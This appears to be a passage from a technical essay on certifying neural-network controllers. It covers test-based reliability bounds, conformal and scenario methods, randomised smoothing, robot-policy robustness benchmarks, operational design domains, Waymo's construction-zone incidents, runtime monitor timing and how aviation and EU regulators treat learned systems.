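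A search can also miss a violation because of how the tester describes the inputs. Competition teams can choose how many points define an input signal and how to connect them, so some tools may have searched a set of signals that contains no violation. In the two-layer method, the inner search tries only 100 runs per deviation. If none of them fails but another run would, the outer search treats the deviation as tolerated and may move away from it.

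For the same reason, difficulty in finding failures is hard to interpret. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, ran the falsifier S-TaLiRo on a steam condenser with a conventional controller and with four learned ones. S-TaLiRo found a failure of the conventional controller in all 30 attempts, in 0.2 seconds on average. It found failures of the learned controllers in 24 to 29 attempts, and took about a minute or more on average. They conclude that learned controllers are harder to verify. But the learned controllers may have kept the pressure within its limits more reliably, leaving fewer failures to find.

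## What does a run of passed tests establish?

A search that finds no failure gives no lower bound on the margin, the largest deviation the controller can always withstand. If the tester instead draws the tests at random, a run of passes can support a numerical claim about how often the controller fails, but not about the margin.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of the conditions it will meet, and each test draws its conditions independently from the same source. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester chooses c, the acceptable chance of being misled. A run of n passed tests rules out failure rates above p, with confidence 1 − c, when

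(1 − p)^n ≤ c, or n ≥ ln c / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 and 95% confidence, c is 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is −2.9957 and ln 0.999 is −0.0010005, their ratio is 2,994.2, and the tester needs 2,995 passed tests. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by p. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 tests for the same claim.

Short runs establish very little. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses the bound to decide when a software agent may act without review. It considers requiring ten trials without a failure, which would rule out only failure rates above 26%. It also warns that the bound applies to each action, not to a long period of operation. At a failure rate of 0.5% per action, 1,000 actions have a 99.3% chance of including at least one failure.

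The 95% confidence level means that a controller with a failure rate above 0.001 would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. It is not the probability that this controller's failure rate is 0.001 or lower.

### A billion hours

The target for catastrophic failures in aircraft is about one per billion flight hours. By the same formula, showing that an aircraft meets this target would take about three billion failure-free hours, which is 342,000 years for one aircraft or 342 years for a thousand flying without a break. Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

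Simulation can be much faster. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would simulate three billion hours in about four months. But the result would apply only to the simulator. If the simulator leaves out something that causes a failure every million hours, the real system misses the target by a factor of a thousand, however many simulated hours the controller passes.

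Redundancy reduces the testing needed only if the controllers are known to fail independently. If three controllers each fail once in a thousand hours, and do so independently, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. A few thousand hours of testing for each might then seem enough. But Butler and Finelli argue that showing independence by experiment at such low failure rates would take as much testing as the original claim. Copies of the same network, as in the runway example, are especially unlikely to fail independently.

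### Which conditions the tests represent

A controller can rarely fail in random tests and still fail under the worst-case error, as the earlier loop with a sensor error shows. The network commands −0.7 times its measurement, x starts at zero and must stay within 0.5, and each run lasts four steps. Suppose the tester draws a new sensor error uniformly between −0.4 and 0.4 at every step. A run then fails only if all four errors are close to the same extreme, which happens about once in 47,000 runs. A tester who makes 2,995 runs has a 94% chance of seeing no failure, and may correctly claim a failure rate below 0.001. But if a badly calibrated sensor always reads 0.4 too low, every run fails.

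The claim therefore depends on the distribution that the tests came from. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each test case to be as likely in testing as in real operation. A different share of night landings can change the failure rate, just as it can change the runway network's average error.

Independence matters just as much. If a tester records 3,000 landings over 30 days, and each day's wind decides whether all of that day's landings succeed, there are only 30 tests, which rule out only a failure rate above 9.5%. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that a car's successive decisions are at best approximately independent. Their example is a monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. Many logs record that the monitor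 failed, but not whether it intervened needlessly or missed a real danger. Salako and Muhammad show that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to account for the missing detail.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces pass or fail with a score for how badly each run went. The tester sorts the scores of K runs from best to worst. If the next run is exchangeable with these, meaning that the order of the runs carries no information, it is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it does worse than the run in place l is therefore at most 1 − l/(K + 1). This bound holds for any distribution of scores.

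Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, applied this to a simulated car that must pass three obstacles and reach a target. They drew a box of permitted states around the planned path at each step. A run's score was the total distance by which it strayed outside the boxes or missed the target. They simulated 1,000 runs from each of three starting regions, with disturbances up to three times as large as the design assumed, and every score was zero. The chance that the next run has a score above zero is then at most 1/1,001, so they report a guarantee of 99.9%. They also enlarged one of the starting regions by 10%, 20% and 30%, and all the runs still passed.

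The 99.9% is an average over all the sets of 1,000 runs that the researchers might have drawn. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, distinguish this from a claim that holds with high confidence for the particular set drawn. By the zero-failure bound, 1,000 passes rule out a failure rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence. They rule out a rate above 0.1% with only 63% confidence, and reaching 95% takes the same 2,995 runs as before.

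Xu and colleagues also drew a fresh disturbance at every step, so a steady push in one direction almost never occurred in their tests. They chose sampling because reachability tools scale poorly to many state variables and long runs. That reason is less convincing for a car with three state variables, since three tools in ARCH-COMP proved the requirement for a similar car. However, their controller uses a separate network for each step, which would make a proof take more work.

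### The scenario approach

The bounds above assume that the engineer finished the design before drawing the tests. The scenario approach covers designs chosen using the test data. Suppose the engineer simulates N runs and chooses the narrowest band around the planned path that contains all of them. Every run fits the band by construction, so the engineer can't count those runs as passes when applying the bounds above.

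O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, set out the correction. If the design has d adjustable numbers, the chance that it fails on more than a fraction ε of new samples is at most

the sum, for i from 0 to d − 1, of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N. For a band with a single width, d is 1 and the sum is (1 − ε)^N, the zero-failure bound again. With ten adjustable numbers, a claim of 0.001 at 95% confidence needs about 15,700 samples. The average failure rate is at most d/(N + 1), which for d = 1 matches the conformal claim.

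The result requires independent samples and a convex optimisation problem, but training a neural network is not convex. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) avoids this problem by training a controller and a certificate function in the ordinary way, then finishing the certificate with a linear program over sampled states, which is convex. This handles larger systems than the paper's method based on strict bounds, but the certificate's conditions may fail on a small set of states, and the safety conclusion requires them to hold there too. Even a small set can matter a great deal in a closed loop, because many runs may pass through it.

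### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random tests to obtain a worst-case claim about sensor errors. The engineer adds noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to the network's input, and measures how often the result is still acceptable. Let p be that probability and let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For any deviation of straight-line size B, the probability of an acceptable result is at least

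Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

A deviation shifts the bell curve of noisy inputs by B. In the worst case, all the unacceptable inputs lie beyond a flat boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the curve's center. Shifting the curve by that distance puts half of it past the boundary, so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is 0.233.

The tester has to estimate p, but knows the noise distribution exactly because the engineer created it. At 95% confidence, 299 passes in a row establish that p is at least 0.99. Ten times as many passes raise that lower bound to 0.999, but raise the radius only to 0.309. A larger σ would raise the radius faster, if the controller still works with noisier measurements.

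An engineer can run a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and take a majority vote, so it is enough for each copy to have a better than even chance of the right answer. In a control run, each measurement receives its noise only once, so no vote is possible, and at the full radius the guarantee is only an even chance of success. To guarantee success in 90% of runs, the deviation must stay below 0.104.

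The standard proof also fails when an adversary acts at every step. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) explain in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the noise at the first step affects where the plant goes, and the adversary can observe this before choosing the next deviation, so the disturbed inputs over the whole run no longer follow a shifted bell curve. They prove that the formula still holds, because an adversary who adapts can do no more harm than one who uses the entire allowed deviation on a single number at the first step.

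However, B now limits the deviation over the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared deviations at all steps. A radius of 0.233 allows a deviation of 0.023 at each of 100 steps, or 0.007 at each of 1,000. Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates for the video game Pong were useful for a single point but did not extend to a full game. For single points of Pong and for balancing a pole on a cart, the average score guaranteed under any attack was still higher than the score an unprotected network achieved under an actual attack. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) builds on this method and trains controllers to enlarge the certified radius.

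### Levy and Perl's proposal for regulators

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using sampled evidence as the basis for approving high-risk AI systems. They argue that laws such as the EU's AI Act require developers to show that a system is safe but don't specify what failure rate is acceptable or how to measure it. Under their procedure, a public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input disturbances, ε. The developer must then show that the failure rate within ε is at most δ.

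The second stage uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the network's weights. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and creates many randomly disturbed copies. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It then tests whether these values follow a normal distribution, transforms them if not, and uses the fitted curve to estimate how often the network's confidence in a wrong answer would cross a set threshold. gRoMA averages the results over many inputs of the same category and adds an error bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one.

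Their example is an emergency braking system with a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. They divide this failure budget among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often a car would encounter it. They describe the steps but give no measurements, so the example illustrates how the method would be applied but doesn't show that a real system could pass.

It probably could not, given the number of inputs required. Levy and Perl point out that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size in advance, but they do not calculate it. Bounding an average to within 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, which would take 73,000 years at a million per second. The zero-failure bound needs only 4.6 billion passes for the same limit per input. But the target is per hour, and a camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour.

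RoMA avoids such sample sizes by extrapolating from a fitted normal curve. A few thousand samples can show that the middle of a distribution looks normal but contain almost no information about events with a probability of 10⁻⁹. On the ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact counts and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. That is a strong result for ordinary failure rates, but an error of one percentage point is ten million times the braking target. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the values are not normal, and that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic region.

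The authority must choose δ, but the proposal does not specify how, and Levy and Perl call for public deliberation on the question. The authority and the developer must also agree on ε, and a certificate that covers the wrong disturbances would be of little use. The method does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside ε, and it tests individual outputs, not the car's path. Its most useful feature may be that the developer can't choose the acceptable failure rate after seeing the results.

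### Robot policies with billions of parameters

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot arm. Such models can have billions of parameters, while the controllers in ARCH-COMP have at most a thousand units. No current verifier can analyze a model that large in a closed loop, so the evidence comes from tests.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of these tests. It is built from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, and varies seven named conditions: camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, lighting, background, sensor noise, object layout and the wording of the instruction. Most have declared ranges or sets. For example, the camera can move to between 1.01 and 2 times its normal distance or turn by 2 to 10 degrees, and there are 416 possible distracting objects.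 According to *DIVA* (2026), the 10,030 variants include 1,599 for the camera, 1,142 for lighting and 1,525 for layout. The official protocol runs each variant once and allows no training on altered scenes.

The table compares the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the models that Fei and colleagues tested, and a version that they retrained on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. It also includes three models from 2026: MCF-Proto from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, w²VLA from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, and the model in *ΔWAM*.

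| Model | Unaltered | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% | 74.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, retrained | Not given | 92.8% | 30.3% | 94.9% | 77.6% |
| MCF-Proto | Not given | 69.7% | 66.0% | 98.3% | 82.1% |
| w²VLA | 88.6% | 9.8% | Not given | 87.0% | 67.3% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 58.4% |

Robustness to one changed condition is weak evidence of robustness to another. ΔWAM performs almost as well from a new starting pose as from the original one, but fails in two fifths of the altered layouts. w²VLA is hardly affected by a change in lighting but nearly always fails when the camera moves. Retraining on varied scenes raised success by 37 percentage points under camera changes, but by only 9 points under changes in starting pose. Combined changes are harder still. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000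 times under each pair of conditions they chose, and it performed worse than the separate results would predict if the effects were independent.

A model can also pass for the wrong reason. OpenVLA-OFT passed tests with reworded instructions largely by ignoring the instructions. Its success rate on one group of tasks barely changed when Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether. When they changed the requested item from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the model tended to carry out the original task.

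These success rates do not measure margins. MCF-Proto's 98.3% under altered lighting is the best in its column, but it failed on about 19 of 1,142 variants, and each of those is a breaking deviation inside the declared range. The benchmark sorts its variants into five levels of difficulty by how often four models failed on them, not by the size of the change. To establish a margin for camera movement, an engineer would need to find the smallest movement that causes a failure and run each variant more than once.

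### A proof about a model or tests of the system

The case for proof is supported by the highway controller, where a verifier found faults that random simulation had missed. But a proof applies to equations, which may not describe the real plant correctly. A test on the real vehicle includes its actual camera, tyres and delays, along with everything the modeller forgot, and it works for a network of any size. However, it can miss the conditions in which the controller fails.

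Some methods combine formal verification with random sampling. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues use a verifier to find the largest disturbance that each of many randomly chosen images can withstand. They then estimate the size that a large share of images, such as 95%, can withstand. In their experiments on image classifiers, 100 to 200 images were enough to tell reliably which of two networks was more robust. Suppose a verifier proves that no disturbance of size 0.01 or less causes a failure on any of 59 random runway photographs. The zero-failure bound then gives 95% confidence that the same is true of at least 95% of such photographs.

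A proof can also reduce the number of tests needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes how an assessor can start with some confidence that a self-driving car meets its safety goal, perhaps from verifying its safety subsystems, and update it as the car drives without failure. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a proof is correct and fits the real system, so that failures are negligible. The assessor cautiously assumes that if the proof is wrong or doesn't fit, the failure rate is just above 0.001 per test. After 747 passed tests, the assessor can be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 0.001.

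For a failure rate of one in a billion hours, the same calculation requires about 750 million failure-free hours, though an assessor who was already 95% sure would need none. At this level, the claim depends almost entirely on the reasons for believing that the proof fits the real aircraft, and any affordable amount of testing adds little support.

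## What happens when a deviation was not on the list?

An assessor can be wrong about whether a proof fits the real aircraft because the proof omits a kind of deviation, as the runway claim omits fog. Doubling the certified crosswind would not make the claim cover fog. This is the central objection to certifying a controller by its margins, and a better verifier would not resolve it, because the list of deviation classes is one of the verifier's inputs.

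### Where the classes come from

Hazard analysis works backwards from harm to the deviations that could cause it. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues describe several examples in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), including a drone that inspects underground mines, where GPS does not work. Its engineers started from hazards such as flying too close to a surface, hitting equipment and, at worst, causing an explosion. The drone gets too close to a wall if its position estimate is wrong by more than the clearance it keeps, so position error is one class of deviation, measured as a distance. Loss of signal is another, measured in seconds.

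Incident records add causes that analysts missed or underrated. In July 2026 the head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to self-driving car companies about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. According to Claims Journal (2026), cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. These records identify a condition but not the size of the deviation. There is no obvious way to measure how far a road with flares differs from one without, so an engineer may only be able to include emergency scenes in the operational design domain or exclude them.

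Flooding is easier to measure because water has a depth. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that Waymo's driverless taxis might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA notes that Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as an interim remedy.

Engineers can also measure how far the real plant departs from its model. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for catching space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation until tests on a physical testbed exposed the hardware's limits. Suppose an engineer runs the real plant from the earlier small loop for 1,000 steps, and the model's prediction of the next x is never wrong by more than 0.06. A class of pushes up to 0.06 then covers all those steps, whatever caused the errors, and is well within the gust margin of 0.25. By the conformal argument, the next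 error exceeds 0.06 with probability at most 1 in 1,001, provided conditions stay the same, which they may not if the season changes.

### Breaking a domain into parameters

A structured operational design domain makes omissions easier to notice. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to define such a domain but does not prescribe how. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from the German Aerospace Center (DLR).

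The developers first describe who will use the system and in which situations, including some beyond its limits. They then sort the operating conditions into fixed surroundings, environment (such as weather and radio links) and moving things, including the aircraft itself. Each row of the resulting table gives a parameter, its range and whether the domain includes or excludes that range. The developers then derive a more detailed table for each learned component, adding the effects of other equipment, such as sensor errors, and columns for the source of each value and its expected distribution.

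Werner and colleagues applied the method to PYCASX, an experimental collision avoidance system in which neural networks compress large tables of advice. The table for the whole system has 37 rows and excludes terrain, structures and adverse weather. Some of the finer ranges follow from others. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the system covers at most the next 60 seconds. If one climbs and the other descends at full rate, they close 10,000 feet in that time, so the difference in altitude ranges from −10,000 to 10,000 feet.

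The final table lists 18 parameters for the horizontal part of the system, although the count in the text is 16. The MLEAP research consortium's earlier definition for the same use has six.

| Parameter | MLEAP | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Time to loss of separation | 0 to 101 seconds | 0 to 60 seconds |
| Distance to the other aircraft | 499 to 185,318 feet | 0 to 122,000 feet |
| Speed of the other aircraft | 0 to 1,200 feet per second | 0 to 600 knots |
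| Type of aircraft | Not listed | Aeroplanes only |
| Horizontal acceleration | Not listed | Up to 1.5 g either way |
| Own turning ability | Not listed | At least 3° per second |
| Pilot's reaction time | Not listed | 0 seconds |
| GPS error | Not listed | None |

Werner and colleagues give the MLEAP speeds in feet per minute, but they almost certainly meant feet per second, because 1,200 feet per minute is only 12 knots.

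The six parameters in the MLEAP definition are the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network plus the time value that helps select the network. The definition leaves out everything else, such as whether the aircraft can turn fast enough to follow the advice. It does not mention aircraft type, so it also covers helicopters. Werner and colleagues add that nobody will monitor a parameter in service if it is missing from the definition.

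The finer table still provides no margin for two of the parameters it adds, GPS error and the pilot's reaction time, because it fixes both at zero. Werner and colleagues argue that GPS is accurate and that only uncommon causes, such as solar storms, produce larger errors. For the reaction time, they follow earlier research. But two aircraft flying head-on at 600 knots each get about 10,000 feet closer in five seconds, so a pilot who takes that long to respond is well outside the domain. The table also cannot express conditions that link several parameters or describe how a parameter changes over time. For parameters without a fixed value, the distribution column is blank until the developers have collected their data.

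Under the method, developers assume that any parameter they have not listed does not affect the system, and they must validate that assumption. The 2025 preprint of the same title stated that a domain is complete only if no safety-relevant parameter is missing. No calculation can establish completeness, so experts review the table, compare it with existing standards and look for further parameters in other datasets. For the vertical part of PYCASX, the available dataset used only four parameters to describe encounters, and all four were already on the list. This is weak evidence of completeness, because other researchers had built that dataset for an earlier version of the same system.

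### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is a car industry standard for hazards that arise even though no part has failed. It sorts scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether the vehicle is safe in them, as the software company Ansys explains in *What is SOTIF*.

On the runway, a crosswind within the certified margin is known and safe. Fog is known and unsafe if testers have seen the network fail in it, and the operator can then forbid landings in fog. A new hangar is unknown but safe if nobody considered it and the network does not react to it. A fresh line of tar could fall into the dangerous group, unknown and unsafe, if the network mistakes it for the centre line. A certificate can show that a known scenario is safe, but it does not reduce the number of unknown ones.

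According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the standard requires proof that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and that it is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones. Evidence for the second requirement has to come from conditions that nobody selected, such as ordinary operation, because a longer list of known scenarios does not establish it. The zero-failure bound helps because it covers every cause, named or not, but for catastrophic failures it requires far more landings than is practical.

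The engineer can also estimate how often new kinds of condition will turn up, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The engineer assigns each logged landing to one kind of condition, then divides the number of kinds that occurred exactly once by the number of landings. If 20 kinds occurred once in 10,000 landings, about one landing in 500 will bring a kind never seen before. Many of these will be harmless, so the unsafe share is probably smaller. The result depends on how finely the engineer sorts the log, since a landing filed under "dry runway" will not count as new even if there was a line of tar on the surface.

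The search for unlisted deviations continues after release. ISO (2022) devotes a clause to observing the system in operation and resolving problems that appear.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo's robotaxis have a strong average safety record but have repeatedly had trouble with one operating condition. The case does not involve a certified margin, but it shows how little we can infer from an average about a particular condition.

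By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that over roughly that distance they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune). An independent IIHS study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police.

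In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and, by 29 June, had updated the software on all those that could operate without a driver.

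On 5 November, three cars entered another construction closure, on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

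These incidents therefore did not appear in crash statistics. Even if such a condition does cause crashes, it may barely change the average crash rate. If one mile in 10,000 passes a closed lane, and a crash is 100 times as likely there as elsewhere, the overall rate rises by only about 1%.

Construction zones were also a known condition. By June, Waymo had described the problem in a recall and changed the software, but its cars entered another closure five months later. After a condition is named, someone still has to show that the vehicle recognises it and responds correctly.

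### Handing over in time

The monitor mentioned earlier can also switch to the backup controller at the edge of a certified set, provided the backup is simple enough to verify separately. In a simulated warehouse described by Farrell and colleagues, a program monitors the distance between a robot on an overhead gantry and a human operator. The mine drone's fallback after a failure such as signal loss is to retrace its path and land.

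The monitor has to act well before the deviation reaches the certified margin. In the small loop, the next x is 1.2x + u + w, the network commands u = −0.7x, and x must stay within 0.5 of zero. The certified margin for the gust w is 0.25. The backup commands u = −1.2x, which cancels the 1.2x term. The next x then equals w, so the backup can handle gusts up to 0.5. Its commands are larger than the network's, so the designers keep it in reserve.

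Suppose the handover takes one step, during which no command reaches the plant. With gusts up to W, the network keeps x within 2W, but during the handover x can grow to 1.2 × 2W + W = 3.4W. This stays within 0.5 only if W is at most 0.147, about two fifths less than the 0.25 allowed without a handover.

The monitor also needs time to react. If it takes four steps to confirm a reading, five steps pass between the gust reaching the alarm level and the end of the handover. If gusts can strengthen by 0.01 per step, they can grow by 0.05 in that time, so the alarm level must come down to 0.097. If the wind gauge can also read 0.02 too low, the level comes down to 0.077, less than a third of the certified margin. This is slightly cautious, because x lags behind a growing gust. In general:

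alarm level = largest deviation that still allows recovery − growth rate × delay − measurement error

The result depends heavily on how quickly gusts can strengthen. If they can strengthen by 0.05 per step, they can grow by 0.25 before the handover ends, and no alarm level gives enough warning. A certificate for the whole arrangement must therefore include a limit on how fast the deviation can change, and the engineer must justify that limit too.

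### What a monitor cannot see

Some deviations produce no sign until it is too late to respond. A car with weak brakes behaves normally until it has to brake. The monitor could test the brakes by applying them briefly, but a gentle test may not reveal a fault that appears only at full force.

Other deviations look like harmless ones. Suppose the sensor in the small loop always reads 0.36 too high. The network overcorrects, and x settles at −0.504, just past the limit, while the sensor shows −0.144. A correct sensor and a steady push of −0.072 would produce the same readings and the same commands. A monitor that uses only these signals can't tell the two cases apart, so it may report a small push well within the certified margin while the loop is already unsafe. A second, independent position sensor would reveal the error.

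Conditions that the system must recognise from images are harder still. Software that does not recognise a construction zone cannot detect that the car has entered one, but information from outside the car can help. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials can send manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone, which driverless cars must avoid or leave. Waymo's June remedy also included better advance identification of planned construction zones and more help from remote staff. Both measures work only if someone knows about the closure and reports it in time.

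### Learning the disturbance in flight

A controller can also estimate an unfamiliar disturbance as it operates and keep a larger safety distance while the estimate is poor. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, do this for a drone that must keep away from obstacles. They write the drone's motion as

rate of change of x = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x)

where x is the state, u is the command, f and g form the known model, and d is an unknown disturbance that can change over time. A small neural network learns d from recent flight data. Conformal prediction then compares the network's predictions with newer data, giving the most recent errors the most weight, and produces an error bound D. A hundred times a second, the controller looks for the command closest to the desired one that satisfies a barrier condition for every disturbance within D of the estimate. If the network predicts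 badly, D grows and the drone stays further from the obstacles. As the predictions improve, it can fly closer.

The true disturbance is never directly measurable, so Pan and colleagues prove a bound based on how well the model predicts the state:

D = ½(Lₜlₜ + Lₕlₕ) + (Lₕ + 2)q

Here q bounds the error in the predicted state. Lₜ and Lₕ limit how fast the true and learned disturbances change with the state, and lₜ and lₕ limit how fast the true and predicted states change over time. The engineer has to know Lₜ, a property of a disturbance that nobody has identified. This is a weaker requirement than naming the disturbance, but a sudden gust could exceed the limit.

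The proved bound is also very conservative. In one simulation with a changing disturbance, the version that learned online with this bound stayed 2.62 metres from the obstacle on average, compared with 1.59 metres for a robust controller that did not learn the disturbance. With an approximate bound, which estimates d from the change between successive measurements, the average distance fell to 0.36 metres. No version of Neural Barriers entered the forbidden zone in the simulations.

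In the physical experiment, a 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight around two obstacles while three fans blew a wind of 7.6 metres per second. It had to stay at least one metre horizontally from the centre of each obstacle. Pan and colleagues used the approximate bound with a 90% confidence target. The table gives averages over five flights.

| Controller | Average distance from the forbidden zone | Flight time inside it |
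|---|---|---|
| Robust, no learning | 0.27 m | 0.06% |
| Older adaptive method, two versions | 0.06 m | 53% |
| Neural Barriers, first training after 4 seconds of data | 0.18 m | 1.43% |
| Neural Barriers, first training after 20 seconds of data | 0.16 m | 0.38% |
| Neural Barriers, trained on one earlier flight | 0.14 m | 0.41% |
| Neural Barriers, trained on two earlier flights | 0.12 m | 1.38% |

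Learning let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the robust controller did, with far fewer violations than the older adaptive method. But every learning version entered the forbidden zone, for up to about two seconds in a 150-second flight. The proof does not cover these flights because they used the approximate bound.

The probability in Pan and colleagues' guarantee applies to each moment separately, although they describe the guarantee as holding at all times. With a 90% target, the true disturbance could lie outside the predicted range for about 15 seconds of a 150-second flight. This does not always cause a violation, since the drone may be far from an obstacle at the time, but the guarantee is much weaker than a 90% chance of completing the whole flight safely.

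The method does not require identifying whether wind or an extra load is pushing the drone off course, because it responds to the effect on the motion. The disturbance must still fit the form d(x), which depends on the state and not on the command. A failing motor does not fit this form, because it delivers only a fraction of each command, so its effect changes as soon as the command does. Sensor errors do not fit either, and the experiment largely avoided them by tracking the drone's position with an external motion-capture system.

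## What do certification authorities ask for today?

Certification authorities ask developers to declare the conditions in which a learned system is meant to work, and to show that it works there. They rarely specify how large a deviation it must withstand. The table compares six regimes. Three are in aviation: the draft rules of EASA, the European regulator; the ED-324/ARP6983 standard that a joint EUROCAE and SAE committee is writing; and the FAA's project-by-project approvals. The others are UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, the EU AI Act and the EU Machinery Regulation.

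| Regime | Must developers name deviations? | Numerical margins | Formal proof | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Indirectly, through a declared domain | None; the applicant proposes bounds | Under study | Only in draft guidance |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Indirectly, through requirements and data | None; set for each system | Left open | Left to a second issue |
| FAA | Indirectly, as disturbed inputs | None; set for each system | Case by case | Not excluded if the weights are frozen |
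| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, as traffic situations | Yes, for the whole car | Relies on tests and an audit | Any technique |
| EU AI Act | Only in general terms | None | Left open | Any technique |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Only in general terms | None | Left open | Any technique |

The aviation rows cover only the rules written for AI. Older rules still apply, so a neural flight controller would also have to meet the usual 6 dB gain margin and 45-degree phase margin.

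### EASA's guidance and draft rules

EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that it sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1 the system helps a person decide. At Level 2 it acts automatically under a person's oversight, and at Level 3 it acts with little or no human involvement. A network that steers an aircraft along the runway while a pilot watches would be at Level 2. This scale is separate from the assurance levels A to E.

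EASA's current guidance for Levels 1 and 2 is Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. It is not binding, but EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. On 10 November 2025 the agency published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which gives detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework in the first to each area of aviation. The terms of reference for the whole rulemaking task, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02, so that paper is a good guide to what the rules will require.

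EASA's Issue 02 has separate objectives for stability and robustness. A trained network is stable if small changes in its input, such as sensor noise, cause only small changes in its output. The developer has to verify this across the declared domain. The network is robust if it still performs well in adverse conditions. Issue 02 does not specify how large the input changes should be or how much the output may change in response. A developer who declares a range for sensor error has named a deviation class and its size. But a developer can also declare a domain that leaves no margin for such error, as in the PYCASX table, which set GPS error to zero.

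Another objective, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds", which limit how much worse a network may do on new inputs than on the data its developers used. These bounds usually apply to average error, so they are closer to the sampling results discussed earlier than to a margin.

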